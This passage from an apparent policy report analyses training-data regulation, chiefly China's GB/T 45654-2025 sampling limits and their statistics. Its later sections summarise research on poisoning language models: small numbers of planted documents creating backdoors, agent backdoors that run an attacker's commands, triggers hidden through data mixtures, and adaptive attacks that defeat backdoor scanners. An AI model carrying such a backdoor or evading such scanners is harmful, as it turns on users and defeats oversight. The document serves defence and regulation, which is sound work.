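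Faisal reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's filing procedure by the end of October, but not how many of these the police checked or how they chose them, so the percentage is hard to interpret. If the police went first to companies they already suspected, the share among all companies would be lower. The figure also combines several problems, so it does not show how many companies could not trace their data. In the only case described in any detail, a leading developer left its suppliers to vet and train the outsourced workers who labelled its data, and did not supervise the work.

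The result is still a warning about relying on paperwork, because the models and services the police inspected were already registered. 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reprints part of the bureau's statement, including its warning that filing is a condition of entry and not proof of safety. The bureau found that most operators had concentrated on stopping their models from producing unacceptable output and had no verifiable control over how data moved through their systems or what they used it for.

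The bureau also warned companies that a written policy is worthless in an inspection if they cannot prove they followed it, and may count as evidence of poor management. It advised them to keep records throughout the life of the data so that they can trace each source and explain each use. A provenance threshold should likewise depend on the records rather than on the policy, because a company can write a good data policy in a week but cannot easily recreate two years of missing crawl logs.

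### A stricter threshold

The Chinese tests count items, datasets and contracts. A stricter rule could set a minimum for the share of tokens with a complete record:

Traceable share = tokens with a complete record ÷ all tokens used in training

Both counts should include a token each time the model trains on it. Counting tokens rather than datasets gives large sources more weight than small ones. A developer may have valid licences for 39 of its 40 datasets (97.5 percent), but if the remaining one supplied half the tokens, the traceable share is only 50 percent.

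The regulator would also have to define what counts as a complete record. A lenient definition might require the source, the date and the method of collection. A strict one would add the legal ground for using the data, such as a licence, the user's consent or proof that the website allowed crawling at the time.

Even a high threshold leaves a lot of data unexplained. At 99 percent, the developer of the example model could have no records for 150 billion of the model's 15 trillion tokens, as much text as 1.5 million books of 100,000 tokens each. A better rule might require records for 100 percent of purchased data and user input, because the developer dealt directly with the supplier or user, and allow a small margin for crawled data.

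Several kinds of developer could not meet such a rule:

- Those that rely on old crawls may have no record of the time of collection or the site's rules, and cannot reconstruct them.
- University groups and small companies often depend on open datasets that combine earlier datasets. If the people who compiled those kept poor records, nobody further down the chain can repair them.
- A company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model may know nothing about the pretraining data. Its traceable share would be close to zero unless the rule counted only the data it added.
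- A developer that trains on another model's outputs can record the provider and version, but not the data behind that model.

Large developers with their own crawlers could meet the lenient definition most easily. They would fail the strict one if it required a licence for every web page, rather than evidence that the owner had not refused. A firm that trains a small model entirely on licensed legal texts might meet both definitions. The regulator could soften the effect by applying the threshold only to data collected after a certain date, and by requiring developers of open-weight models to publish the traceable share of their data for others to use.

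If a developer finds poisoned text, full traceability would help it find and remove everything else from the same site. It would not make the data safe, since an attacker can plant poisoned text on a page with a perfect collection record.

Enforcement is the larger difficulty. In the introduction to its translation of GB/T 45654-2025, CSET writes that it is unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter parts when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. A token threshold would be harder to enforce, because the inspector would have to draw random samples from the stored training data and match them to the records. If the developer chose the sample, or had deleted the data after training, the inspector would have to trust the developer's figure.

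## Setting a limit on unacceptable content and testing it by sampling

Complete records show where data came from, but a reviewer still has to check what it contains. Nobody can read all 15 trillion tokens used to train the example model, so the reviewer has to judge the whole dataset from a sample. China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets numerical limits for this check, and any regulator that limits content will have to do the same calculations.

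### The standard step by step

The standard covers training data, the finished model and the running of the service. For the content of training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China set out this sequence:

1. Before collecting from a source, the developer samples it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer must not collect from it.
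2. After collection, the developer samples what it took from each source. If more than 5 percent is bad, it must not train on that data.
3. The developer filters all the remaining data with keyword lists, classifiers, spot checks or other methods.
4. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (such as text, images, audio or video). At least 96 percent must be free of listed faults.
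5. Software checks at least 10 percent of each type of data. At least 98 percent must pass.

The second source check is useful because a crawler may collect different pages from the ones the developer sampled. But the standard gives no sample size for either source check. If a developer samples 20 pages of a website and finds one bad page, the share of bad pages in the sample is exactly 5 percent, which does not exceed the limit. A website where 10 percent of the pages are bad would pass such a check 39 percent of the time.

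Whether data passes also depends on how a source is defined. If an open dataset combines 20 websites of equal size and one is wholly unacceptable, the dataset counts as one source exactly at the 5 percent limit, so the developer may use it. But the developer must give up a large forum if 6 percent of its posts are unacceptable, even if a filter could remove most of them.

Data can meet the sampling limits even with a weak filter. If 5 percent of the items in every source are bad, a filter that removes 21 percent of the bad items and no good ones lowers the bad share to 4 percent. Removing 31 percent of them lowers it to 3.5 percent, where the data will nearly always pass the hand check.

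The standard is much stricter about the labelled examples used in post-training. If the examples teach the model a task, people must check a sample of every batch, and the developer must discard the whole batch if they find any illegal or unhealthy content. A second person must approve each example that teaches safe behaviour. These rules are needed because a model's 100,000 fine-tuning examples would rarely appear in a sample of 4,000 drawn from billions of web pages.

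### Requirements and reference methods

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended national standard, as the "T" indicates, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an entry in an online register of AI rules, classes it as guidance. It has practical force because it is meant to support China's filing procedure for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Another 133 services completed that procedure in September and October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

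The standard makes the 5 percent limit mandatory and requires that all data be filtered. The manual and machine checks, with their limits of 96 and 98 percent, are in the appendix of optional reference methods. The main text sets no figure for how clean the filtered data must be.

TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, proposed all three numbers before the standard was issued, in its October 2023 draft of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), kept them as requirements and added the second source check. In May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published a draft national standard that moved the two sampling checks to a reference appendix, where they have remained.

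| Version | Hand check | Machine check | Status of both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 draft | 4,000 items from all data, 96 percent | 10 percent of all data, 98 percent | Proposed requirement |
| February 2024 document | Same | Same | Requirement |
| May 2024 draft standard | Same | Same | Reference method |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | 4,000 items of each type, 96 percent | 10 percent of each type, 98 percent | Reference method |

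Although the limits were requirements, missing one did not automatically stop a service. Under the February 2024 document, a company that missed a limit had to explain what it had done and how it planned to comply, and its report could conclude that it had partially met the requirements. That document also required developers to filter out "all" illegal and unhealthy content, which was hard to reconcile with a sampling limit that allowed 4 percent. The 2025 standard requires developers to filter all data but does not require a perfect result.

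Sampling each type of content separately made the hand check stricter. If 1 percent of a dataset's items were videos, a sample of 4,000 from the whole dataset would include about 40 videos. Even if all of them were unacceptable, the developer would still be allowed 120 more faults. The assessor now has to check a separate sample of 4,000 videos. The same problem remains for languages because all text counts as one type, so a language that makes up 1 percent of the text still contributes only about 40 items to the text sample.

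### What the hand check proves

A limit of 96 percent allows 160 faults in 4,000 items. If a share *p* of the dataset is bad and the sample is random, the chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 160 faults:

P(pass) = Σ C(4000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 160

C(4000, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 4,000 items are faulty. A dataset that is 3.5 percent bad passes about 96 percent of the time. The chance of passing falls to 52 percent for a dataset that is 4 percent bad, 7 percent for one that is 4.5 percent bad, and 0.2 percent for one that is 5 percent bad. The check can reliably tell a 3.5 percent dataset from a 5 percent one, but it is poor at judging datasets near the limit. If a dataset passes with exactly 160 faults, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident only that its bad share is below about 4.55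 percent.

A sample with no faults supports a much lower figure. Setting the clean-sample formula from the record checks equal to 5 percent gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 4,000 clean items, this "rule of three" gives 0.075 percent. If the example model's data consists of 1,000-token documents, there are 15 billion of them, and 0.075 percent would be about 11 million. Finding faults that rare takes more than a random sample of this size.

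All these figures assume that the reviewers recognise every fault. If they miss one in five, a dataset that is 5 percent bad looks 4 percent bad, and its chance of passing rises from 0.2 percent to 52 percent. A regulator can measure the miss rate by mixing items with known faults into the sample and counting how many the reviewers find.

The result also depends on what counts as an item, which the standard does not define. If faults are scattered at random across 1 percent of pages, about 10 percent of ten-page documents contain at least one. The same text would pass if the assessor counted pages but fail if they counted documents. A stricter rule should set the length of an item, for example at 1,000 tokens.

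The reference method doesn't stop a developer from drawing another sample if the first one fails. With three attempts, a dataset that is 4 percent bad would pass at least once 89 percent of the time, and one that is 4.5 percent bad would do so 19 percent of the time. To prevent this, the regulator could have the developer submit a digital fingerprint of the final dataset before the regulator chooses the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the sample.

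### Why the machine check needs known error rates

For the example model, 10 percent of the data would be 1.5 billion documents. With a sample that large, chance plays almost no part in the result, but the classifier's mistakes do. Its sensitivity is the share of bad items that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items that it leaves alone. The share it flags in total is:

Flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

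The flagged share consists of the bad items the classifier catches and its false positives. The data passes if this share is no more than 2 percent. The table shows the share that four classifiers would flag in the same dataset, in which 3.5 percent of items are bad.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged share | Result | Highest bad share that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.80 percent | Pass | 9.5 percent |
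| 50 percent | 99.9 percent | 1.85 percent | Pass | 3.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 99.9 percent | 3.25 percent | Fail | 2.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 97 percent | 6.05 percent | Fail | None, since even clean data fails |

A developer with a better classifier is therefore more likely to fail, which discourages developers from improving their classifiers. The standard calls for classifiers that cover all 31 listed risks but sets no minimum accuracy. It is more specific about keyword lists. The reference method calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each political or public-order risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The length of a list is a poor measure of its accuracy. A list containing the names of terrorist groups will flag news reports as well as propaganda, and will miss propaganda written in slang.

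If the error rates are known, the reviewer can work backwards to the true share:

p = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the classifier with 50 percent sensitivity, a flagged share of 1.85 percent gives the correct bad share of 3.5 percent. The hard part is measuring the sensitivity. The developer could run the classifier on the 4,000 items that people have already checked, but only about 140 of those would be bad. The sensitivity could then be anywhere from roughly 42 to 58 percent and the bad share from 3.0 to 4.2 percent, a range too wide to show whether the data meets a 4 percent limit. With 1,000 known bad items, the range for the bad share would narrow to between 3.3 and 3.7 percent. The developer would need to collect those items from the same kinds of data, because a classifier that works well on English news may work badly on Chinese forum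 posts.

If the developer uses the same classifier to filter the data and then to check it, the filter will already have removed everything the classifier would flag. The pass rate will then be near 100 percent, however much bad content the classifier missed. The standard does not require a different tool for the check. A stricter rule could require one, along with its measured error rates.

### Three ways to tighten the limit

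A regulator can raise the required pass rate, enlarge the sample, or set separate limits for each hazard. This table shows the chance of passing the hand check under the current rule, with a required pass rate of 99 percent, and with a sample four times as large.

| Bad share of dataset | Current rule: 160 faults in 4,000 | Higher pass rate: 40 faults in 4,000 | Larger sample: 640 faults in 16,000 |
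|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 97 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 54 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 3.5 percent | 96 percent | Under 0.1 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 4 percent | 52 percent | Under 0.1 percent | 51 percent |
| 4.5 percent | 7 percent | Under 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.2 percent | Under 0.1 percent | Under 0.1 percent |

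Raising the pass rate to 99 percent requires no extra labelling, but the developer has to discard more data. Suppose 3.5 percent of the data is bad, and a filter catches 80 percent of the bad items while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the sound ones. The filter would cut the bad share to about 0.76 percent, which is usually enough to pass, but it would also remove 48 sound items for every 28 bad ones. A developer starting with 15 trillion tokens would lose about 700 billion tokens of sound text.

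Filtering would remove more acceptable material on some subjects than on others, because the acceptable items a filter flags often discuss a forbidden subject, such as a history of terrorism or a leaflet on sexual health. Cleaner data also does not guarantee a better-behaved model.

A larger sample makes the result more reliable without changing the limit. A dataset that is 4.5 percent bad would almost never pass, and one that is 3.5 percent bad would almost never fail, so careful developers would benefit too. A larger sample also takes more labour. At two minutes an item, checking 4,000 items takes about 133 hours and checking 16,000 takes about 533. That labour costs little compared with training a leading model, although long videos would take more time to check.

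A cheaper change is to make the developer prove that the data is under the limit. If the rule required 95 percent confidence that the share of faulty items was below 4 percent, a sample of 4,000 would pass with at most 139 faults instead of 160. A developer whose data was only slightly under the limit could pay for a sample of 16,000, which would pass with just under 600 faults (3.7 percent).

The current pass rate treats all faults alike, so all 160 permitted faults could be terrorist propaganda, or all could be insults about someone's age. A regulator could set separate limits, keeping 4 percent for mild faults and allowing far less for the worst. By the rule of three, showing that a hazard affects less than 0.01 percent of items requires a sample of 30,000 items with no instance of it, which takes 1,000 hours to check. If the sample contains such an item, the developer has to search for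 the rest and may have to discard an entire source.

Each extra test also gives a sound dataset another chance to fail. If it had a 5 percent chance of failing each of 31 independent tests, it would fail at least one about 80 percent of the time. Separate limits for a handful of serious hazards would be more practical. They would also do more to prevent serious harm than either of the other changes, because under a single limit, all the unacceptable content allowed could still be of the worst kind.

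### What counts as a fault

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight come under violations of "socialist core values". They include incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information".
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or health.
- Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets.
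- Seven concern individuals' rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two apply to sensitive services such as medical information, and cover content that is inaccurate or of no help to the user.

The 5 percent limit on sources uses the first four groups, and the pass rate uses all five.

Some of these risks are hard to identify from a single item. A reader cannot tell from one page whether it discloses a trade secret, and using algorithms for unfair competition is a matter of company conduct rather than page content. The first four groups also each end with a catch-all, such as "other types of discriminatory content". Two careful reviewers could therefore count different numbers of faults in the same sample, and with a limit of 160, a disagreement over 20 items could decide the result.

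The list doesn't include weapons or malware, although TC260 told developers in its 2024 document to pay attention to AI that might write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. A paper on how to make a virus more infectious could therefore count as sound data, and a dataset containing thousands of such papers could pass.

### The censorship objection

Chinese officials and researchers present content limits as a condition for using AI widely. The standard's introduction says generative AI has brought many new risks along with its convenience, so safety baselines are urgently needed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, argued that the industry can grow sustainably only if safety is built in.

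Some also treat political content as a security matter. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, lists "ideological infiltration" among the new dangers of generative AI, alongside contaminated data and privacy leaks. It also reports a speech by Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who argued that the public needs to know how safe AI is before daring to use it, and that regulators need to know how to measure its safety before daring to regulate it. That is a reasonable case for numerical limits, regardless of which content they cover.

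Critics object to what the limits cover. In its introductions to TC260's documents, CSET distinguishes risks widely recognised abroad, such as bias and copyright infringement, from rules specific to China's tightly censored internet, such as how to answer questions about its political system and history. In *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, its translation of the draft companion standard on training data, CSET says the draft's definition of safety also includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

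The sampling procedure does not separate these purposes. A page that incites violence against an ethnic group counts as one fault, and an accurate news report that harms the "national image" may also count as one. A 97 percent pass rate therefore does not show how much of the material the developer removed was political.

Tighter limits would increase the pressure to censor. A developer that has to reach 99 percent, and is unsure which political text an assessor will reject, has good reason to delete anything doubtful. The standard limits how often the finished model may refuse harmless questions, but not how much acceptable text a developer may remove from the training data. Removing text may also have a more lasting effect than blocking answers, because a model trained without text about an event can provide little information about it.

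Every content limit involves a political judgement, and many democracies also ban incitement to hatred or violence. But "harming the national image" is far broader than incitement and can cover true, peaceful statements. A regulator that wanted the method without the censorship could use a closed list of hazards with no catch-alls, limit the share of acceptable text that filters remove, and publish the number of removals for each hazard. The published figures would show if a government later added political content to the list.

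### Enforcing the limits

The hand check is unlikely to make the standard hard to enforce, since a small team could finish it in a week, though CSET has doubts about enforcing the stricter parts. It is harder to make sure that the sample was random, that the reviewers were strict and that the developer trained on the data they checked.

There is some evidence that official pressure changes what companies do. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the regulator's campaign, says that four major chatbot services, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, have tightened their review of training data and outputs. This is the regulator's own account, and it gives no pass rates. The campaign's main figures, 5.61 million items removed and action against more than 49,000 accounts, cover online material, not training data.

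The results of the 2026 police inspections were less favourable. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau said the most common form of sham compliance was having security equipment that went unused and rules that went unenforced, 每日经济新闻 reported. That would include a classifier that a company bought for the filing and then left switched off.

Outsiders can seldom check for themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, many of the models are older than the standard, and the count excludes tests of data. Still,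 companies that rarely publish model results are unlikely to volunteer the pass rates of their training data. A regulator could require them to publish the sample size, the number of faults of each kind and the classifier's error rates, none of which would reveal the data itself.

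## Looking for rare or hidden faults that sampling misses

A limit such as 4 percent makes sense for faults that do more harm as their share of the dataset grows, as garbled text does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fixed share of the data used to pretrain language models, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to the corrupted share raised to some exponent, so a developer that removes half of its garbled text can expect a better model. The exponent changed with the model's size and the length of training, so no single percentage suits every model.

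Other faults do harm even when they make up far too little of the data for a percentage limit to catch. A few hundred planted documents can create a backdoor, and even one illegal image of a child is unacceptable.

### How many planted documents it takes

Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more planted documents to poison a larger model. They pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all the largest, had about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the data and trained each combination three times.

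To look for the backdoor, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, but they worked about equally well in both.

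Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues planted examples in the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the attack's success depended mainly on how many they planted, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The behaviour in these experiments, writing gibberish, is simple, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

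*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more harmful behaviour: a model working as an agent issuing an attacker's command on the user's machine. The planted text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, and the trigger could occur in a user's own request. After clean post-training, the researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once on 92.7 percent of the prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion model.

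This attack used about 500,000 documents (0.1 percent of the data), far more than 250. With a rarer trigger and only 2,500 documents, the largest model's rate fell from 20 percent of prompts to 1.4 percent. The 1.4 percent figure is very rough, because it comes from a single training run and 20 times as many documents gave only 0.8 percent. A regulator should not assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor. But even the largest amount of poisoned data was a small fraction of the 4 percent that the Chinese hand check allows.

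People may already be selling this kind of attack. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a covert trade in poisoning AI models, but its summary is AI-generated and so is weak evidence.

### Searching for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 planted ones. The bad share is 0.00000025, and the chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes at least one of them is:

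1 − (1 − 0.00000025)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent

A 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 250 documents requires a sample of about 12 million, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 0.00000025). At two minutes per document, that is 400,000 hours of reading, or about 200 people working full time for a year. If the same 250 documents were among the example model's 15 billion, the sample would have to contain 180 million documents. A reviewer who drew one would still have to recognise it, and it would then count as only one of the 160 faults permitted under the hand check.

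The machine check doesn't help much either. A scan of 10 percent of the billion documents would cover about 25 of the planted documents. If the classifier flagged all 25, the flagged share would rise by 0.000025 percentage points, and the limit is 2 percent.

Scanning everything is more promising. A classifier that catches 90 percent of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of sound ones would flag 225 planted documents and about a million sound ones. Rather than read a million documents to find 225, the developer could delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1 percent of its data. That would leave 25 planted documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

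But an attacker can plant more. If they plant 2,500 items, the same classifier would miss 250, which is enough for the attack to work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* therefore concludes that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost every planted item. A classifier is also unlikely to catch 90 percent of an attack that its makers have never seen, particularly if the planted text reads like ordinary prose.

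### The warning about 0.01 percent false text

Chinese officials have also warned about tiny amounts of bad data. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reported a notice from the Ministry of State Security on 5 August 2025. The notice said that harmful output can rise by 11.2 percent if 0.01 percent of training text is false. Science and Technology Daily (2025) added that the rise is 7.2 percent when 0.001 percent is false. Both reports mention research but name no study. *China's Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution*, a Global Times report reprinted in the Vientiane Times, gives the same figures but names a different ministry, probably by mistake.

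The figures closely match those from a New York University study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 medical topics in the Pile, a widely used training dataset. They replaced some of the text on these topics with AI-written falsehoods, trained new models on the altered copies and checked the models' answers. They then reduced the share of false text to see when the effect would disappear.

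When false claims about vaccines made up 0.01 percent of the training data, more than 10 percent of answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. At 0.001 percent, the lowest share tried, the figure was still more than 7 percent.

If this is the ministry's source, "harmful output" meant only wrong medical answers. The ministry also described 11.2 percent as an increase, while the news reports describe similar figures as a share of all answers. If 10 percent of a clean model's answers were already wrong, a relative increase of 11.2 percent would bring the total to 11.1 percent, but an increase of 11.2 percentage points would bring it to 21.2 percent. Anyone basing a limit on this figure should take it from the journal article, not the warning.

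It matters more for a review that the study's poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, and that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, did not repair them. But NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that a program comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. A developer can run such a check on a hosted model, but users of an open-weight model can leave it out.

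The table applies the sampling formulas to the doses in these experiments, treating shares of text as shares of items.

| Share of bad items | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 percent (250 in a billion) | 0.1 percent | 12 million |
| 0.0005 percent (lowest dose in the agent experiment) | 2 percent | 600,000 |
| 0.001 percent (lower vaccine dose) | 4 percent | 300,000 |
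| 0.01 percent (higher vaccine dose) | 33 percent | 30,000 |
| 0.1 percent (main dose in the agent experiment) | 98 percent | 3,000 |

In the last row, the reviewer would probably see about four of the bad items. The dataset would still pass, because the hand check allows 160.

### Harmful data with no visible fault

Even a reviewer who read every item would miss some faults. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend.

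The effect of a training example can also depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 planted examples linked to a habit of answering in German. None of the examples contained a German word, and the model kept answering in English. They then added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind and trained the original model on the mixture. It answered in German 72 percent of the time when the trigger was present and never otherwise.

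They found a similar effect with harmful behaviour. When they mixed clean examples with planted ones, the share of misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. These were fine-tuning experiments on small models, and unrelated clean data did not produce the effect by itself. But the results show a weakness in testing a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it alone, which is a natural way to do it. The batch could look harmless in the test but still create a backdoor in the real training run. A better test would use the same mixture of data as the final model.

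The same amount of bad data can also do more or less harm depending on which examples it contains, and a pass rate would not show the difference. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5 percent of a set of harmful examples made models misaligned up to 60 percent of the time, while training on a different 5 percent did so 20 percent of the time.

### Illegal images of children

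Possessing even one sexual abuse image of a child is a crime in most countries, so the only defensible limit is zero. Sampling cannot enforce that limit, as LAION-5B shows. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes LAION-5B as a public dataset of billions of images, which developers had used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The dataset held links and captions, and developers downloaded the images from the linked sites.

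In December 2023 the Stanford researchers reported 3,226 suspected abuse images in the dataset, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is fewer than one in a million of the dataset's 5 billion images. A random sample of 4,000 would have had about a 0.3 percent chance of including one.

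The researchers found the abuse images by hashing. A program turns each image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with hashes of images that child protection organisations have confirmed as abuse. The developer can therefore check a dataset without anyone looking at the images or sharing copies of them. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so resizing the image or saving it again defeats the check. A perceptual hash is based on what the image looks like, so it can still match after small changes. But it sometimes matches an innocent image, so someone with legal authority to view the material has to confirm perceptual matches.

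Hashing very reliably finds unaltered copies of listed images, but it cannot find an image that nobody has reported and may miss a heavily edited one. The Stanford researchers had also checked only part of the dataset, so it probably contained thousands more abuse images, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). Data with zero matches may therefore still contain abuse images that the check could not recognise.

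The organisation behind LAION-5B took the dataset down and later republished it with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports. This did not change models already trained on the original or copies people had already downloaded.

A practical rule would require developers to check every image against current lists when they collect it, and again just before training because the lists grow. They would have to report any confirmed match to the authorities and search everything else from the same source. The Stanford team worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and reported the original links to law enforcement, according to Fortune (2023).

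Fortune also reports that researchers had previously thought image generators produced abuse images by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. If models can do that, removing every illegal image from the training data would still leave some of that ability. A developer could also exclude one of those two kinds of image, but would still need to check the finished model.

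### Controlling who can add data

No list of known planted text exists, so it makes sense to limit who can add text to the dataset. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text.

This control is strongest in post-training, where the developer can identify every contributor, log each change and have a second person approve it. It can still fail, because developers often buy post-training data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could get a job with one.

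This control is much weaker on the open web, where even a reputable website may let strangers edit its pages. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training dataset. A developer can lower this risk by collecting older versions of pages, which editors have had time to correct. A reviewer can confirm that the developer did this but cannot confirm that every author was honest.

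### Matching known items and removing duplicates

Hash matching also works for text and whole files. A developer or regulator that discovers a poisoned document can publish its hash so that others can search for exact copies. China's internet regulator could do this for the files in the nine open-source datasets it took down in 2026. As with images, the method finds almost every exact copy but cannot detect new items.

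Removing duplicates doesn't require a list. If an attacker plants the same document 250 times, this step leaves one copy, far fewer than the number that worked in any of the experiments. Software that looks for near-duplicates can also catch lightly edited copies. Documents with different wording will get through, so removing duplicates is likely to stop only careless attackers. It is more useful against accidents, such as a false news story that a thousand websites have copied.

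Both methods take little enough compute to run on all the data. A regulator could reasonably require everyone to use them, provided it did not accept a clean result as evidence that the data was free of poison.

### Testing the trained model for backdoors

If planted items get past the data review, a reviewer can still look for a backdoor in the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

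These results are for backdoors that always produce the same output. The scanner may miss a trigger that varies or depends on context, and it has no formal guarantee. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the clean-sample formula, the true rate could be as high as 21 percent.

Scanners can do much worse against an attacker who knows how they work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that inspects a model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but found 0 of 16 when the attacker had adapted to it.

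Some methods can point to a hidden fault without confirming it. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the backdoor trigger of a 7-billion-parameter model, but none of them set off the backdoor. A human tester could use these phrases as a starting point, but an automatic pass-or-fail test based on the model's responses to them would have passed the model.

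A positive scan is therefore a good reason to delay a release until someone has investigated, but a negative scan is weak evidence that the model is safe. Keeping some test methods secret would make it harder for attackers to prepare for them, but also harder for outsiders to judge how good the tests are.

Since nobody can guarantee clean data, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* considers it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions and require a person to confirm risky commands. These protections can work even if nobody knows the trigger. But they do not remove the backdoor, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has to set them up again.

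### Tracing a fault to its source

Once a developer has found a planted document, good source records help them find everything else from the same source. Those records help less when a model behaves badly and nobody knows which data caused it. In that case, the developer can use training data attribution, which estimates how much each example influenced the model's behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used it to identify which harmful examples mattered most. Because this is only an estimate, a developer should confirm it by retraining a small model without the suspected items. That test can also mislead if it leaves out the clean data that gave those items their effect.

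A regulator can test tracing by picking 100 random items from the stored training data and asking the developer to produce, within two days, each item's source and everything else that came from that source. The regulator could require success on all 100.

The regulator can run a similar numerical test on filters and matching tools by inserting 300 harmless, specially marked documents into a copy of the data and counting how many the developer's tools catch. If the tools catch all 300, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that they miss less than 1 percent of documents of that kind. The result applies only to the kinds of document inserted, so the regulator should use different kinds in every review.

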